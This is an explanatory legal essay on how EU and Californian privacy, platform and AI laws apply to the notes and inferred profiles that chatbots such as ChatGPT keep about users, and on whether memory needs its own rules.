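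California requires businesses to tell people what kinds of personal information they collect and why, at or before the time they collect it. California and New York also have laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, is unusual in making memory part of its definition of an AI companion. The system must retain information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction, and it must also ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

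Yet New York only requires companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours in a long one. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice if a reasonable person could be misled, with regular reminders for users known to be minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Neither law, as passed in 2025, requires a company to tell users that a companion keeps notes about them. It is also debatable whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT meets either law's definition of a companion.

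### The right to see the notes

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company has one month to respond, can take up to two more if the request is complex, and normally can't charge a fee. Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories.

The GDPR's right of access almost certainly covers inferences. The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, whoever produced it. In the 2017 case *Nowak*, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, also says in its guidelines that the right covers inferred data.

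A note such as "is anxious about money" is much closer to the examiner's comment than to the legal analysis in an immigration file, which the court ruled in 2014 was not itself personal data. A company might cite that earlier ruling, but the analysis applied the law to an applicant's situation, whereas the note describes the person.

In a 2023 case about a credit agency, the court held that the copy must also be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the person's data. ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details, so OpenAI probably couldn't answer a formal request for the background profile just by pointing to the summary. OpenAI could still withhold some passages to protect other people, such as a former partner whose behavior the user described.

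The GDPR's right to data portability covers data that the user provided, and regulators have interpreted this as excluding inferences. A user switching to another assistant could demand a portable file of their chats, but not of the profile ChatGPT built from them.

California gives its residents a similar right to know what information a business has about them. The business has 45 days to respond, which it can extend to 90. As Loomba and Leong point out, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) expressly treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information. The state's attorney general confirmed in a 2022 opinion that a business must disclose these inferences even if it generated them internally, although it doesn't have to reveal how it made them if the method is a trade secret.

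### Recommender rules and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, comes closest to requiring an explanation of why someone was shown something. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online platforms to state in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several ways to rank content, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one option "not based on profiling".

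On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under the Digital Services Act's stricter rules for very large services (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The European Commission classed it as a very large online search engine because people can use it to search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

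Article 27 applies to online platforms, which store information and spread it to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that private ChatGPT conversations don't fit this definition, but that the custom versions of ChatGPT that users publish for others do. If they are right, Article 27 doesn't require OpenAI to explain how ChatGPT selects memories for an ordinary chat.

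Article 38 is more promising because it also covers very large search engines. However, the DSA defines a recommender system as something used by an online platform, as Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* explains, so OpenAI could argue that a search engine can't have one. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would leave Article 38 with no effect on search engines even though the article names them.

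From January, OpenAI will probably have to offer a version of ChatGPT search that doesn't use a profile of the user. If ChatGPT has inferred that someone is short of money and lists cheap hotels first as a result, that person should be able to get search results that don't use the inference. OpenAI may already meet the requirement with unpersonalized temporary chats, since Article 38 doesn't say which option must be the default.

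It is unsettled whether any of this applies to a reply written without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search, but that most people mainly experience ChatGPT as a chat. They suggest that the chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. OpenAI would then have to cover memory's effects on users' well-being in an audited risk assessment, but this wouldn't give individual users an explanation of any reply.

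Vetted researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks. If regulators accept that memory is part of the service, researchers could ask for records of stored notes and context windows, which outsiders currently don't have.

### Correcting and deleting

Article 16 of the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data and add to incomplete data. Loomba and Leong give the example of someone with a gluten allergy who asks an assistant to find a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. If the assistant wrongly notes that the user is no longer allergic, the company has an accuracy problem under the GDPR. California law also gives the user a right to correct the note.

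Judgments about character are harder to correct. A user can prove an allergy with a test result, but would struggle to prove that they aren't anxious. They could instead ask the company to add their own statement to the note, such as "I was asking about money because I was writing a budget for my brother".

Article 17 of the GDPR, often called the right to be forgotten, requires a company to erase a user's personal data only on certain grounds. These include that the company no longer needs the data, that the user has withdrawn the consent it relied on, or that the user has validly objected to the processing. There are exceptions, such as for data needed in legal claims, and a court can order a company to keep data, as one did with ChatGPT's deleted chats. Where a ground applies, the duty to erase covers inferences drawn from a chat as well as the chat itself.

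California's right to delete is narrower on this point because it covers only information that a business has collected "from the consumer". A company has to delete a chat in which someone worried about rent, but it could argue that it produced the inference "is anxious about money" itself. If that argument succeeded, Californians could see the inference but couldn't require the company to delete it. ChatGPT and Claude users can delete many such notes in the settings, but only because the companies chose to let them.

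The EU's ePrivacy Directive may also cover memory stored on a user's own device. It requires consent for storing or reading information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies?* that such memory meets the same test as a cookie, the small file a website leaves on a visitor's computer. ChatGPT's notes are on OpenAI's servers, so this argument applies mainly to assistants built into phones and to programs such as OpenClaw, an agent that saves its memory to the user's disk.

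### Regulators on memory

In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published guidance on AI agents that lists memory among the features companies must consider when they apply the GDPR (Inside Privacy, *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*). The company responsible for an agent must also design and document where data flows (Badin, *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective*). A company with this documentation could more easily find every copy of a note when a user asks for its deletion.

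The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, has drafted guidelines on language models and privacy. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines*, the draft lists memory functions among the features that can cause "cross context leakage and persistent profiling". Cross context leakage is much like the cross-domain leakage that Pulipaka and colleagues measured.

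Enforcement has so far tended to concern companion apps broadly rather than memory specifically. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika €5 million, partly because it had not identified a legal basis for using people's data. That September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to report on their companion chatbots and on how they use personal information from conversations. Both actions are relevant to memory, but neither establishes what a company has to tell a user about a stored note.

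### A note about money

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks ChatGPT whether to take a job that she would enjoy more but that pays 10 percent less. ChatGPT advises her to stay in her current job and stresses the value of a steady income. Its background profile of her includes the phrase "is anxious about money", which ChatGPT inferred from questions she asked two years ago while paying off a loan. The reply doesn't mention the profile, and no Sources label appears.

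She can look at the memory summary and correct it at once, but the sentence may not be there. She should then write to OpenAI's Irish company, which is responsible for the data of users in the European Economic Area, and ask for the complete background profile, any inferences about her finances or emotions, and the source of each. If she writes on December 7, 2026, OpenAI has to respond by January 7, or by early March if it extends the deadline. She would probably have to decide about the job before then.

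If OpenAI refuses or doesn't answer, she can go to court or complain to France's data protection authority, which would normally pass the case to its Irish counterpart. The maximum fine for violating these rights is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Whether she can make OpenAI stop using the note depends on OpenAI's legal basis for using it. If OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests", she can object, and OpenAI has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If it relies on consent, she can withdraw it. If it says personalization is part of its contract with her, neither right applies, and she would have to argue that the note is unnecessary or wrong. Turning memory off is much quicker, but she would lose all her other personalization. She can always stop OpenAI from using the note to target advertising at her, because the right to object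 to direct marketing has no exceptions.

The table compares her position with that of a user in California.

| Demand | User in the EU | User in California |
|---|---|---|
| See the note | Yes, within one to three months | Yes, within 45 to 90 days |
| Learn which chat it came from | Unclear | Only the categories of sources |
| Correct it | Yes, or add a statement | Yes, if it is inaccurate |
| Delete it | Yes, if one of the legal grounds applies | The chats, but perhaps not the inference |
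| Stop its use in replies | Depends on the legal basis | No general right |
| Be told when it shapes a reply | No clear rule | No clear rule |

Several rules come close to covering the last row. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2025 case about a credit check, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in such a decision. If a bank's AI had refused her a loan because of the note, she could demand that explanation. But ChatGPT only gave her advice, which she was free to ignore. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, also apply only to significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs.

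The AI Act requires companies that use an emotion recognition system on people to tell them so. The Commission explains that the term covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face. ChatGPT inferred her anxiety from what she typed, so the rule would not cover its note about it. The rule might apply if an assistant had inferred her anxiety from the sound of her voice.

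Her best argument may come from a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S. A man who was both an employee and a customer wanted to know who had looked at his account data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to know when and why staff had looked at it, but not generally to know their names. By analogy, she could ask when and why ChatGPT loaded the note into a context window. A court could reject the analogy, since the bank's staff looked up a customer's file and ChatGPT assembled text for a model. She would also get nothing if OpenAI hadn't kept a log.

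Even a complete log wouldn't show whether the note changed the advice, and no rule clearly requires OpenAI to test that. The law is also unclear about text derived from the note. If she has "is anxious about money" erased, the profile may still contain "prefers secure options", which came from the same chats and could lead to the same advice.

### Whether memory needs its own rules

Loomba and Leong provide good support for the view that general privacy law is enough. Companies can search and edit saved notes, unlike a model's weights, so they can meet their existing legal duties for inferences as well as facts. On this view, the main need is for regulators to enforce users' existing rights.

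Specific rules could also go out of date quickly. A 2024 law requiring a notice for every saved memory would have suited ChatGPT's list of entries, but not the background profile that replaced it two years later. A duty to produce an accurate copy of someone's data applies to both the list and the profile.

New rules can also push companies towards worse designs. Zhang and Zhu warn that if memory stored on a phone needs cookie-style consent and memory stored on a company's servers doesn't, developers may prefer the servers, even though storing it on the phone can be better for privacy. They also cite research that found that a cookie banner must meet 22 legal requirements. They would rather clarify an exception in the EU's planned reform of its privacy laws, so that memory doesn't always need separate consent when it is part of a service the user asked for.

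One argument for specific rules is that rights of access and deletion help only people who use them. The woman in Lyon would have to suspect that a note existed before she could ask for it, and the reply gave her no reason to. Zaman and Hoque, who found that few entries were saved at the user's request, call for memory designs based on consent. A rule that applied when the system saves or uses a note would also protect people who have never heard of the memory feature.

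A one-month deadline is reasonable for searching a bank's archives, but ChatGPT assembles its notes in seconds. If a company can load a note in time to shape advice, it could usually show the user that note before they act on the advice.

EU privacy law already applied to chatbots, but in the AI Act legislators still required a separate notice that people are talking to an AI. This also weakens the objection that legislators should leave such details to general law. The Commission justifies the notice partly as helping people decide how far to trust what they read, and the same reason supports telling them that an assistant's advice draws on a note about their character.

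The first argument is stronger for stored notes, and the second for replies. Users in the EU can already see, correct and often delete what a company has inferred about them, so repeating these rights in a separate memory law would add little. A narrower rule could require assistants to show immediately, on request, which notes were in the context window for a given reply. California could close the gap in its own law by extending the right to delete to inferences.

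Such a rule would require a company to keep a log of the notes used for each reply, and that log would be another copy of the user's private information. If the woman deleted the note about money, the log would still contain it. Legislators could limit this problem by letting companies delete the log after a few weeks and requiring them to remove a note from it as soon as the user deletes that note.
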